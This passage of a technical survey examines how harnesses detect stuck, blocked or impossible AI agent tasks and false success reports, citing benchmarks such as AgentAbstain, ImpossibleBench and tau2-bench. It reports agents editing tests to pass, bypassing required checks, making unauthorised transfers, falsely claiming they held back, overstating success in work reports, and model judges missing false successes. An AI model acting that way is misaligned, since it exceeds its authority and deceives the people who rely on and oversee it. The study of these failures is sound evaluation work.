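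In programming, the size of successive edits gives a rougher signal. Edits of 200, 40, 6 and 1 lines may mean that the agent is close to finishing, or that it is stuck and keeps adjusting the same line. If the same tests fail after every edit, the agent is probably stuck.

Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*, replace the yes-or-no test for repetition with a score from 0 to 1. They combine the thought and the action of each turn into one text and compare it with every earlier turn:

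S(*i*) = the highest value of similarity(turn *i*, turn *j*) for any earlier turn *j*

The first turn scores 0. The lexical version measures similarity with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. For example, "search supplier 11 record" and "search record supplier 11" share three of their four words in order, so they score 0.75, although an exact comparison would treat them as different. "Find vendor eleven" scores 0 against either because it shares no words with them. A semantic version addresses such paraphrases by comparing embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. In a third version, a language model judges directly whether the turn makes progress.

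Cao and colleagues trained small models on successful runs by GPT-4.1, a process called distillation, and tested them on mathematics and web-search questions. The small models repeated themselves much more than GPT-4.1 did. Their lexical scores sometimes approached 0.9, and the gap widened in longer runs and with smaller models. The three versions of the score correlated above 0.92, so on these tasks the lexical score, a word comparison that takes little compute, was a good substitute for the other two.

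The researchers then used the score to penalise stagnation during training. The average number of turns across eight small models fell from 4.14 to 3.66. Accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points over ordinary distillation on the kinds of task used in training. Penalising repeated words did not have this effect, and the strongest such penalty reduced one model's accuracy on web-search questions from 66.6 to 61.6 per cent.

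The score is harder to use as an alarm in a running system. Some tasks naturally involve harmless overlap, so Cao and colleagues mainly analyse the gap between a small model and GPT-4.1, but a live agent usually has no such reference run. The lexical and semantic versions also leave out the tool's result, so an agent that polls for mail would score close to 1. The small models had at most 8 billion parameters and ten turns, so the results may not carry over to a much larger model that runs for days. A model acting as judge can mistake stagnation for progress.

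### Turns without tool use

Codex Goals and Claude Code can both start new turns without the user, so each needs a rule to detect an agent that keeps producing text without doing any work. Both rules check whether the agent has used any tools.

According to *Codex Source Dive (II)*, Codex makes several checks before it continues a Goal in an idle thread. A waiting message from the user takes precedence. Codex does not continue the Goal in Plan mode, in which the agent proposes work without carrying it out. If the budget is spent, it issues a request to wrap up instead of continuing. The harness also suppresses the next automatic turn if the previous one contained no counted tool activity, so a model that writes "I will now continue with the tests" and then runs nothing does not get another automatic turn.

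Claude Code has a `/goal` command that sets a condition for the agent to reach, and a separate model checks the condition after each turn. According to Anthropic's documentation, if Claude keeps answering that model for "several turns in a row" without using a tool, Claude Code stops the loop, prints a warning and returns control to the user. The goal stays set, and checking resumes after the user's next prompt. The documentation, which covers versions up to at least 2.1.269, doesn't specify exactly how many turns trigger the stop.

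Codex's rule reacts sooner, which saves money but penalises an agent that spends one turn thinking through a difficult design. Neither rule stops an agent that reads the same file every turn, because reading a file counts as tool use. A harness would also need a repetition detector to catch this.

### What budgets can detect

A budget limits the steps, tokens or time a run can use, and stops the run when it reaches the limit. This works even if the agent rewords a repeated action, because a budget does not compare actions. A step limit ends a fast loop, while a token limit also catches a run that takes few steps but sends a very long conversation to the model at each one. If a tool call hangs, the agent uses neither steps nor tokens, so only a time limit will end the wait.

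However, AutoControl points out that a step or time budget cannot distinguish a productive loop from a stuck one. *The cognitive companion* reports a default limit of 25 steps in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. An agent that tried record 10 every ten minutes, using one step per attempt, would reach that limit after four hours. The same limit would stop a healthy migration at the ninth record if each record took three steps.

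*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* reports that iteration caps were too coarse for catching loops, because they took effect only after many more repetitions than fingerprints needed. The agent it describes still kept a cap as a last resort, which seems right provided that the harness records which limit ended the run. Cloudflare's *Durable recovery*, which describes how agents resume after interruptions, has separate stop reasons for a lack of progress, too many attempts and an exceeded work budget. Knowing the reason helps a person decide whether to extend the budget, which may be reasonable if the task was still advancing but will not help if it was repeating itself.

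### Searching source code for unbounded loops

A budget works only if it covers the loop that runs out of control. Suppose an agent may take ten turns per call, and an outer loop calls it again whenever an evaluator rejects its answer. The cap then limits the turns in each call but not the total.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for such gaps with IAL-Scan, a tool that analyses source code without running it. It searches for "infinite agentic loops" (IALs), in which model calls, tools or handoffs can keep triggering one another without an effective limit. The tool graphs which operations can lead to which others, finds the cycles, and discards those with a reliable limit. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as reliable. A language model, GPT-5.5 by default, then filters out doubtful candidates.

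The search covered 6,549 Python repositories of agent applications. IAL-Scan found 340 candidates and reported 74 after filtering. Manual review confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects, which gives a precision (the share of reports that were correct) of 91.9 per cent. In all six false alarms, the code had an effective limit that the tool missed.

Unlimited retries were the most common pattern (17 cases), followed by unlimited tool calls (16) and multi-agent chats without a turn limit (14). In one case, when the model returns an empty reply, a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tries again, with no cap on retries.

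A confirmed finding means that the reviewers found no effective limit in the code, whether or not they observed a run that never ended. The count of 47 projects is a minimum, because a comparison with two simpler methods uncovered seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed, and all three methods may have missed others. The filtering also varied, retaining 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures in three runs on the same candidates.

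Hou and colleagues exclude loops in which only the meaning of the text shows that the agent is making no progress, because static analysis cannot recognise them. An agent capped at 100 steps would pass their test even if it spent all 100 searching for record 11 in different wordings. Developers can use the method before release to find a missing limit, but they still need a run-time detector to catch wasted work within the limit.

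### Heartbeats, timeouts and slow workers

When a worker goes quiet, there are no new actions to compare. The usual method in distributed computing is a heartbeat, a short message that a worker sends at regular intervals. A monitor notes when each one arrives and suspects the worker if the next takes too long. For a worker *w*, with last(*w*) as the arrival time of its latest heartbeat and *T* as the timeout, the monitor suspects *w* at time *t* when

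*t* − last(*w*) > *T*

A heartbeat may show only that part of a program is still running. If one thread sends the heartbeats and another does the work, the heartbeats can continue after the work has hung. Bernstein's *ProgressWatch* instead checks whether an agent's session log is growing, which ties the signal more closely to the work. It treats a missing log file as a lack of growth rather than an error, since the agent may not have created the file yet. After reporting a stall, it sends no further report until the log grows again. This check misses an agent that retries the same record all night, because the retries keep adding to the log. It may also report a stall when a model spends ten minutes on one hard answer without logging anything.

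Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, analysed how far a system can rely on such suspicions. They considered asynchronous systems, in which messages and computing steps have no maximum duration and a process that crashes never restarts. They judged failure detectors by two properties:

- **Completeness** concerns missed crashes. In its strong form, every working process eventually suspects every crashed process, and never stops suspecting it.
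- **Accuracy** concerns false suspicions. In its strong form, no process suspects another before it has crashed. A weaker form allows mistakes at first but requires them to stop eventually.

Completeness and accuracy are each easy to achieve alone. A monitor can be complete by suspecting every worker, or accurate by suspecting none, but it would be useless either way.

In an asynchronous system, a timeout cannot guarantee both that every crash is detected and that no working process is suspected. Suppose that a worker's last heartbeat arrived at 12:00 and the timeout is 30 minutes. The worker may have crashed at 12:01, or it may be working normally while a network fault delays its next heartbeat until 12:40. At 12:31 the monitor has the same evidence in both cases, so it must make the same decision. If it suspects the worker, it is wrong in the second case, and if it keeps waiting, it has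 not yet detected the crash in the first. A longer timeout makes false suspicions rarer but delays the detection of real crashes, and it cannot rule out false suspicions because message delays have no upper limit.

Chandra and Toueg's main result is that a detector can be useful even if it never stops making mistakes. Their example is consensus, in which processes must agree on a single decision. Earlier work had shown that no deterministic method can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous system if even one process may crash. Chandra and Toueg proved that consensus is possible if a majority of processes keep working and the detector eventually suspects every crashed process and eventually stops suspecting at least one working process. Timeouts can provide such a detector if delays eventually stay below some limit, even an unknown one, because the monitor lengthens the timeout after each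 false suspicion until the timeout exceeds that limit.

Applying this theory to agents takes some care. A model's response time usually stays within a range that a monitor can learn, but a supplier's reply time may have no such limit. The theory also concerns processes that stop, whereas a looping agent can keep sending heartbeats on time. And if a harness mistakes a slow agent for a stopped one and starts a second agent on record 12, both may write the row. It is safer to check the state of the work before replacing a silent agent.

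### Claude Code's check-ins on background work

Claude Code takes this approach with background work, such as a long-running command or a subagent (a second agent working on part of the task). If this work is still running when a turn ends, Claude Code postpones its check of the goal. According to Anthropic's documentation, a check-in is due once the work has delayed the goal check for 30 minutes. Claude Code then lists the running tasks and prompts Claude to read their output, keep waiting for any that are progressing, and fix or stop any that are stuck.

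The second check-in comes an hour after the first, and later ones follow every two hours. When an interactive session is idle, Claude Code can start a turn by itself to deliver a check-in, up to three times per goal between the user's prompts. Check-ins require version 2.1.234 or later, those in idle sessions require 2.1.236 or later, and the limit of three applies from 2.1.246.

Suppose an agent starts an import in the background and ends its turn at 18:00, and the user goes home.

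| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:00 | The turn ends with the import still running |
| 18:30 | First idle check-in |
| 19:30 | Second idle check-in |
| 21:30 | Third idle check-in, with a notice that idle check-ins are now paused |
| 22:00 | The import hangs |
| 08:30 | The user returns and types a prompt |

If the import had finished at 22:00, Claude Code would have delivered the result to Claude as a new turn. Because it hangs instead, no event starts a turn, and the failure goes unnoticed for more than ten hours. The cap keeps an abandoned session from using tokens indefinitely, but it also stops Claude Code from looking for failures after three and a half hours. The user can change the first interval, and the later ones change in proportion. With a first interval of 60 minutes, the check-ins would happen at 19:00, 21:00 and 01:00. The last would catch the hung import, but a failure at 18:05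 would go unnoticed for almost an hour.

At each check-in, Claude can read what the import has printed, which gives it more evidence than a timeout alone. But if the last line is "connecting to server", the output may look the same whether the server is slow or the connection is dead. Scripts that run Claude Code non-interactively have less protection, because in that mode it delivers check-ins only at the end of a turn. If a command hangs and the agent has no turn left to finish, a check-in may never arrive.

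## Recognising blocked and impossible tasks

A stall detector would flag both records 10 and 11, although one is only locked and the other no longer exists. Before it retries, waits or asks for help, the agent needs some idea of what would remove the obstacle.

### Six kinds of obstacle

| What would remove it | Example | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| A retry | The old system times out | Try again after a pause, a limited number of times |
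| Another method | The export tool fails, but the agent may also read records one by one | Switch to the other method |
| Information | Two suppliers share a name and the request does not say which one it means | Look it up, or ask |
| Permission | Record 10: the agent's account may not open it | Ask the administrator for access |
| An outside event | Record 12: the supplier has not replied | Set a review date and wait |
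| Nothing | Record 11: the old system no longer holds it | Report this and ask whether to change the goal |

An agent can usually handle the first two rows without help. It is blocked if it needs permission, depends on an outside event, or lacks information that only another person has. Only the last row describes an infeasible task.

The first error message often doesn't identify the cause. The agent's search for record 11 returned "no match", but some systems return that message for records an account is not allowed to see, so record 11 might be locked, like record 10. The "access denied" error on record 10 might also come from an expired login. The agent can check this by trying to open record 9 with the same account. If it opens, the login works and the restriction probably applies to record 10 alone. For record 11, the agent should ask somebody with full access before it reports that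 the copy is impossible.

### When a necessary tool is missing

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested whether agents notice that they lack the tools for a task. They began with 2,327 tasks from four public benchmarks, each with a fixed set of tools. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the tasks, and the researchers compared the tools used in the successful runs. If *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are the sets of tools in three successful runs, and *T* is the full set on offer, then

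*K* = *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ *S*₃  and  *T*′ = *T* \ *K*

*K* is the set of tools that every successful run used, and *T*′ is the set left after the researchers remove them. Suppose three models each move a supplier record. The first uses search, export and import; the second uses list, export and import; and the third uses export, import and compare. All three used export and import, so the researchers would remove both. An agent with the remaining tools could find the record but not move it.

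This method produced 1,036 infeasible tasks. Two annotators examined a sample of 283 and confirmed that 268 (94.7 per cent) were infeasible. In eight of the other 15, a remaining tool could do the missing tool's job. For example, a search engine could be used in place of a dictionary.

The instructions told each model to assess first whether its tools were sufficient, and to answer STOP with a reason if they were not. They also ruled out workarounds and answers from memory. The main measure was the False Continue Rate (FCR), the share of infeasible tasks on which a model failed to stop:

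FCR = P(model judges the task feasible | task is infeasible)

The table gives averages over the four benchmarks. Token counts are in thousands and cover infeasible tasks only.

| Model | Success on original tasks (%) | FCR (%) | Tokens, early stop | Tokens, run to failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1 | 23.5 | 1.3 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1 | 24.3 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
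| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 59.0 | 44.7 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.2 | 48.9 | 3.6 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6 | 54.6 | 3.0 | 8.8 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5 | 55.4 | 3.8 | 10.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 58.0 | 57.8 | 2.4 | 8.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 58.4 | 61.1 | 2.5 | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9 | 73.9 | 1.8 | 8.9 | 5.0 |

Even GPT-5.5 carried on with almost a quarter of the infeasible tasks, although its instructions told it to check first. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved more of the original tasks than any other model but carried on with more than half of the infeasible ones. In a separate comparison, the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, carried on more often than the version with 70 billion.

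Runs that continued until they failed used 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens as runs that stopped early. Part of that gap may come from differences between the tasks, because each model's average for early stops covers the tasks it recognised as infeasible, while its average for failed runs covers the ones it missed. No run lasted more than ten turns, though, so an agent that works all night could waste far more tokens.

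Cheng and colleagues also examined by hand 100 cases in which a model had carried on. In 91 of them, the model had given a final answer without the tools it needed. They treat these answers as correct and suggest that the models had memorised the benchmarks. But for every model, the count of "correctly completed" infeasible tasks equals the total number of false continues, so the counts do not show that the answers were right. In the supplier task, the equivalent would be a row for record 11 that the agent filled in without reading the original.

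Splitting the work between two models helped. A planner lists what the task requires before an executor calls any tools. FCR across eight pairs ranged from 2.6 to 19.6 per cent, and the choice of planner mattered more than the choice of executor. The paper reports that the average rate fell from 54.6 to 17.5 per cent, but those figures match the rates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone and for a single pair that used it as executor. More seriously, the researchers tested the pairs only on infeasible tasks, so a planner that answered STOP to every request would score zero.

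### Pairing each task with a solvable twin

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) avoids this problem by testing agents on pairs of tasks. The benchmark has 263 pairs in 42 simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair, but in the other, a single change to the request, the data or the tools makes it wrong to act, and the agent should refuse or ask a question. Each change belongs to one of eight scenarios. The examples in the table come from the supplier task, and the last column shows which of the six kinds of obstacle applies.

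| Scenario | When the agent can see it | Supplier example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | Before starting | "Send the supplier its new contract", with no name | Information |
| Ambiguous action | Before starting | "Clean up the supplier list" could mean archive or delete | Information |
| Conflicting constraints | Before starting | Move every record, but add nothing to the new system | Nothing, unless the user changes the request |
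| High stakes | Before starting | Post all bank details to a company-wide channel | Permission, as an explicit confirmation |
| Insufficient tools | Before starting | The agent can read both systems but write to neither | Nothing the agent has; somebody could supply a tool |
| Tool failure | During the work | The only import tool returns an error every time | An outside event, such as a repair |
| Conflicting evidence | During the work | Two documents give different account numbers | Information |
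| Emergent risk | During the work | The agent discovers that importing a row will trigger a payment | Permission |

In 166 of the 263 pairs, the agent can recognise the problem before it starts. In the other 97, the problem appears only during the work. The tool-failure scenario applies only when no safe workaround exists. For example, if the tool for forwarding an email is broken but the agent can read the message and send it in a new email, it should do so. Nothing in these environments changes except through the agent's own actions, so waiting never helps and no scenario resembles supplier 12.

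To score tasks that require a change to the environment, a program checks whether the agent took the critical action, and a language model judges whether the agent's final message refuses or asks for clarification. An agent that should hold back must both avoid the action and send such a message. Tasks that ask only for a report are scored on the message alone.

The main measure, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. If an agent acts with probability *p* regardless of the task, its chance of getting both right is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25 per cent.

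Seventeen models averaged 45.7 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5 per cent, effectively tied with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4, and GPT-4o scored lowest at 33.0. On average, models passed 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1 per cent of those they should have declined. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, passing 91.7 per cent of the former and 43.6 per cent of the latter. Each model ran each task once, the margin is about ±5.5 points, and all the models date from May 2026 or earlier.

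Excessive caution shows up as failure on the solvable twin. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back (79.0 per cent) than at acting (76.5 per cent). Its score for acting doesn't measure how often it refused needlessly, because an agent can also fail a solvable task by missing a required step.

Models did best when tools were insufficient, with a mean paired accuracy of 67 per cent, and worst when evidence conflicted, at 28 per cent. The results for missing tools are fairly close to those of Cheng and colleagues. When GPT-5.5 had passed the solvable task in a pair, it declined the unsolvable one 77.8 per cent of the time. In the earlier study its FCR was 23.5 per cent, so it stopped on 76.5 per cent of the tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much worse in both studies, at 57.2 and 45.4 per cent respectively.

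The results were similar whether a problem appeared before or during the work. In 74 per cent of the failures where it appeared during the work, the agent had seen the warning in a tool's output and carried on, so checking the environment more often would not have helped in those cases.

Liu and colleagues also classify how agents handled the tasks they should have declined. In 59.9 per cent of runs the agent held back and said so, and in 19.7 per cent it carried on. In another 17.8 per cent it took no harmful action but gave no clear refusal or question, which leaves the user with nothing to respond to. In the remaining 2.6 per cent it acted and then falsely reported that it had held back. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before they detected that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

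### ImpossibleBench and the option to flag a task

Earlier evidence suggests that agents cheat less often when they have a clear way to hand a task back. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification. The instructions gave priority to the specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating, for example by editing a test or writing code that detected it.

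On one set of these tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 54 per cent of cases and OpenAI's o3 in 49 per cent. The researchers then let agents submit a phrase that flagged the task for human intervention and ended the run. GPT-5's rate fell to 9 per cent and o3's to 12 per cent, although Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The original instructions had already told agents to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, so giving them a definite way to exit seems to have reduced cheating more than the instruction alone.

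These models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Liu and colleagues cite two 2026 benchmarks on related questions. FixedBench tests whether coding agents leave an already fixed bug alone, and HiL-Bench tests whether agents escalate when instructions are incomplete.

### Codex's three-turn rule

Products that let an agent mark a task as blocked set rules for when it may do so. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, reported the arrival of Codex Goals on 30 April 2026. According to an undated copy of the tool description on CSDN, a Chinese developer site, the agent may mark a Goal blocked only after the same blocking condition has persisted for at least three consecutive Goal turns, counting the user's first turn and any automatic ones. The agent must also be unable to make meaningful progress without the user or a change outside its control. If the user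 resumes a blocked Goal, the count starts again.

Under the prompt reproduced in *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, from about June 2026, the model also may not mark a Goal blocked when an obstacle first appears. Both texts are instructions to the model, so the model has to keep count and decide whether two errors are the same condition.

Suppose only record 10 remains, and each turn takes four minutes and uses 20,000 tokens. The table compares two possible causes of the first error.

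| Turn | The old system is restarting and returns at minute 6 | The account lacks permission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (minutes 0–4) | Error | Access denied |
| 2 (minutes 4–8) | The agent opens the record and moves it | Access denied |
| 3 (minutes 8–12) | No third turn | Access denied; the agent marks the Goal blocked |

In the first case, the rule prevents a pointless request to the administrator. In the second, it makes the agent work for another eight minutes and use 40,000 tokens after an error message has already identified the cause. That delay hardly matters if the administrator takes a day to reply, but it would be two hours if each turn took an hour. If the user resumes the Goal before the administrator has acted, the agent may use another 60,000 tokens to reach the same conclusion.

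The rule also counts turns rather than time. If the restart took an hour, the agent would mark the Goal blocked after 12 minutes, even though a later retry would have worked.

Codex's rule against continuing after a turn without tool activity may cause a further problem. If an agent sensibly decides in its second turn that retrying record 10 is pointless, and says so without calling a tool, it might never get a third turn. The Goal would then stay active with nobody working on it. To reach three turns, the agent may have to repeat an attempt it expects to fail.

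OpenAI advises users to ask Codex for progress reports that include whether it is blocked, and to specify when it should pause. A user could write "pause if the old system refuses access". It is unclear how the model should reconcile such an instruction with the three-turn rule, especially as it has no tool for pausing a Goal. A better rule would depend on the cause, so that the model tries several times after a timeout but asks for access immediately after an explicit refusal.

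### Claude Code's "impossible" verdict

According to Anthropic's documentation, a separate model evaluates a `/goal` condition in Claude Code and returns one of three verdicts: met, not yet met or impossible. If the condition is not yet met, Claude Code starts another turn with the evaluator's reason as guidance. If the evaluator decides the condition can never be met, Claude Code clears the goal and records a failure and the reason for it.

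These verdicts resemble Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal, which an agent drops only when it believes that the goal is achieved or never will be. Here, a second model, the evaluator, makes that judgment with less evidence than the first. By default, the evaluator is a small, fast model that reads the conversation but cannot run commands or open files. If Claude reports that record 11 is gone, the evaluator cannot search for it.

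No verdict fits record 10. "Impossible" would be wrong because an administrator could grant access, but "not yet met" would make Claude keep working on a record it cannot open. Claude Code's limit on turns without tool use will not stop Claude if it keeps retrying. The user can limit the wasted turns by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition.

Record 11 no longer exists. If that means C(11) can never hold, the whole task is impossible, because it requires all twelve conditions. The evaluator would be right to return "impossible", but Claude Code would then clear the goal while record 10 still needed access and supplier 12 still hadn't replied. A more useful condition would be "every record is either moved and confirmed, or listed with the reason why not", which the agent could meet honestly by listing record 11 as no longer existing.

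Claude Code has separate rules for a turn that fails because of an error:

| Cause | Response |
|---|---|
| Overloaded server, dropped connection | Retry up to three times, then pause |
| API rate limit, usage limit, a hook (an automatic check) that ended the turn | Pause, with the goal still set |
| Failed login, exhausted credit, conversation too long to compact, unavailable model | Clear the goal and name the cause |

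The automatic retries and pause notices require an interactive session in version 2.1.269 or later. If a host, such as the desktop app, manages the credentials, a failed login does not clear the goal, because the host can restore access itself.

These rules respond to the cause of an error, whereas Codex's rule counts how often a condition recurs. But they cover only errors that make the whole turn fail. When the old purchasing system refuses access to record 10, Claude receives the refusal as tool output and the turn continues, so none of the three responses applies. A cleared goal may also still be achievable. For example, someone can quickly top up an empty credit balance, but the user then has to set the goal again.

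### Why a missing permission is not a puzzle

An agent exporting records from an old system should look for another way to read a record if the export tool crashes, but not if the system refuses it access. A crash is only a technical obstacle, whereas a refusal usually means that somebody decided the agent may not have the record. If the agent copies the record from an old backup or logs in with a password it found in a colleague's notes, it overrides that decision.

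All three parts of the completion condition C(10) could hold even if the agent had used the colleague's password. An evaluator that checked only the result would record a success, so the task also has to include the limits on the agent's authority.

The restriction on record 10 may well be a mistake left over from an old reorganisation, or it may protect a supplier under investigation for fraud. The agent usually cannot tell which, but the administrator can find out. Asking takes one message and some delay, whereas a wrong guess may expose data or alter evidence, which nobody can fully undo.

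Agents sometimes try to get around such limits. In AgentAbstain's simulated environments, Opus 4.7 bypassed a required check by using a different tool, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. In the high-stakes scenario, among pairs where the model had passed the solvable task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro held back in only 10 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent for Opus 4.7. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents outside such simulations in which their agents exceeded their authorised scope.

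Instructions to persist can make this worse. If a rule requires three turns with the same obstacle before a task counts as blocked, the agent has two more turns to look for a way around it. For record 10, the instructions should let the agent check whether its login has expired, but then require it to ask for access and leave the record alone until someone with authority replies. They should also list what the agent may do without asking, since it could otherwise treat an ordinary step as forbidden and fail to move the other records.

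## How often agents report success that did not happen

An agent that cannot open record 10 may retry, stop or ask for access, but it may also report "all done". Comparing the agent's claim with the actual result gives four possible outcomes.

| | The task is done | The task is not done |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent claims it is done** | Correct report: record 4, moved and confirmed | False success: "all done" while record 10 is still locked |
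| **The agent does not claim it is done** | Finished work that is never closed: all 12 records are in order, but the agent keeps checking them | Honest failure or silence: the agent reports the locked record, or its budget runs out before it reports anything |

The bottom row includes agents that report failure and agents that report nothing. Studies differ in how they count agents that report nothing, and this can considerably change the rate of false success.

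### Shares of failures and shares of runs

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, completes 80 and claims success on 9 of the 20 it fails. It then falsely claims success in 45 per cent of its failures but only 9 per cent of its runs. If it also claims success on all 80 completed tasks, about 10 per cent of its success claims are false (9 of 89). A weaker agent might fail 50 of the 100 tasks and falsely claim success on 15 of them. That is a smaller share of its failures (30 per cent), but its users receive more false reports.

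The main figures in Advani's study are percentages of failed runs. The study covers 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. A program checks whether the database ends in the right state, and 1,730 runs failed this check. Advani searched the last message of each failed run for phrases that claim completion, such as "has been refunded", or admit failure, such as "I cannot". A failed run counts as a false success if its last message contains a phrase claiming completion and none admitting failure. A human reader agreed with 91.5 per cent of the labels in a sample of 200.

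| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes, % of failures | False successes, % of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45 | about 10 |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47–48 | about 10 |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3 | 0.4 |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36 | 6 |

The rule can catch messages that are accurate but incomplete. If an agent pays a refund but fails to change the customer's address, "your refund has been processed" is true, yet the run would count as a false success. The difference between a false message and an incomplete one may not matter much to a customer whose address is still wrong.

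False successes made up 13 per cent of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The low telecom figure is based on only 15 cases. In the airline and retail tasks only the agent can change the records, while in telecom the simulated customer can also act and check the result. Advani suggests that this independent check may discourage false claims, but notes that its effect cannot be separated from other differences on the basis of a single domain.

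The study's second benchmark, AppWorld, has tasks in simulated personal apps for shopping, payments and music. The agent ends by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. The runs came from older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, in four agent designs. Two of the designs never wrote "fail", so Advani excluded them and any runs that ended without a status. In 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failed runs (75.8 per cent), the agent had written "success".

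The rate of false success depends heavily on the denominator. The two remaining designs produced 3,510 runs, about 41 per cent of which were false successes. They wrote "success" 2,014 times, and about 71 per cent of those claims were false. Another 1,042 of their runs ended without a status. If all of those failed too, false successes would make up about 49 per cent of failures instead of 75.8 per cent.

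When agents failed AppWorld tasks and reported a status, they falsely claimed success 88.2 per cent of the time on easy tasks and 70.1 per cent of the time on the hardest ones. On the easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure.

### Why model judges missed false successes

Developers often ask a second model to read a run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench with five prompts, one of which hid the agent's last message and another of which supplied a checklist. The study measures them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If *s* is the suspicion score that a judge gives a run, *F* a randomly chosen false success and *T* a randomly chosen true success, then

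AUROC = P(*s*(*F*) > *s*(*T*)) + ½ P(*s*(*F*) = *s*(*T*))

A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and one that rates every false success as more suspicious than every true one scores 1. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the last message hidden, scored 0.64. If no scores tied, a judge with that score, given one true and one false success, would rate the true one as more suspicious 36 times in 100. Claude did no better (0.63) when Advani gave it the benchmark's task specification, including the expected actions.

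Advani's explanation is that judges take confident closing language as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated runs with confident phrases 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs with admissions of failure. In a small direct test, GPT-4o took failed runs in which the agent had admitted failure and rewrote the last messages in a confident style, leaving the agents' actions unchanged. Two judges each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases.

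Closing language therefore influences judges, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Hiding the agent's last message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score as a judge only from 0.58 to 0.64, and removing everything the agent wrote gave a score of 0.61. The judge also had trouble telling from the tool results alone whether the agent had completed the task.

A much simpler program, which weighs the words and word pairs in a run, did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data. When each method could flag 10 per cent of runs for human review, this program found 72 per cent of the false successes and the best judge found 13 per cent. However, half of the program's flags were false alarms, and its AUROC fell below 0.7 when it was moved between airline and retail tasks without retraining.

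The AppWorld judge results, which peak at 0.54, are harder to interpret. Advani compared false successes with honest failures and had the judges rate whether the agent completed its task. The right answer is "no" for both groups, so a perfect judge would rate them alike and score about 0.5. The word-counting program's 0.95 on AppWorld has a related weakness, because the status the agent wrote already separates the two groups.

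### What coding agents misreport

A report can also mislead about work that is partly or wholly done. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined real conversations between developers and coding agents. They call a claim unfaithful if the agent's own records contradict it or do not support it. In a random sample of 435 reports, 162 (37 per cent) contained at least one such claim, and 57 contained three or more. The 37 per cent is a share of all reports, including those on successful work, and a single wrong number is enough for a report to be counted.

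The researchers sorted the claims by type using a different sample, in which a user challenged a report and the agent then admitted the error. The shares below add up to more than 100 per cent because some claims belong to several types.

| Type | Share of 339 claims (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3 | "Done", although the changes had not reached the place the user asked for |
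| Misreported observation | 13.3 | 14 pending to-do files, when the folder held 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4 | One audio component causes the silence, although no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3 | A new fix is "deployed and healthy", although the health check covered the previous version |

In the first example, a user wanted changes added to an existing pull request, a proposal to merge one branch of code into another. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed a branch and reported "Done". The user then saw that the pull request still showed conflicts, because it tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project and the agent had created a new branch in the main copy. The agent's first attempted fix changed nothing. It then found the mistake, pushed the work to the contributor's copy and checked that the pull request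 contained it.

The tests and the push in this case were real, so a reviewer could have found the error only by checking the pull request itself.

Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median 3). The agent's responses and tool calls took an average of 12.7 minutes of recorded time (median 5.6). These figures cover only errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Unnoticed errors add no follow-up time but may do more damage.

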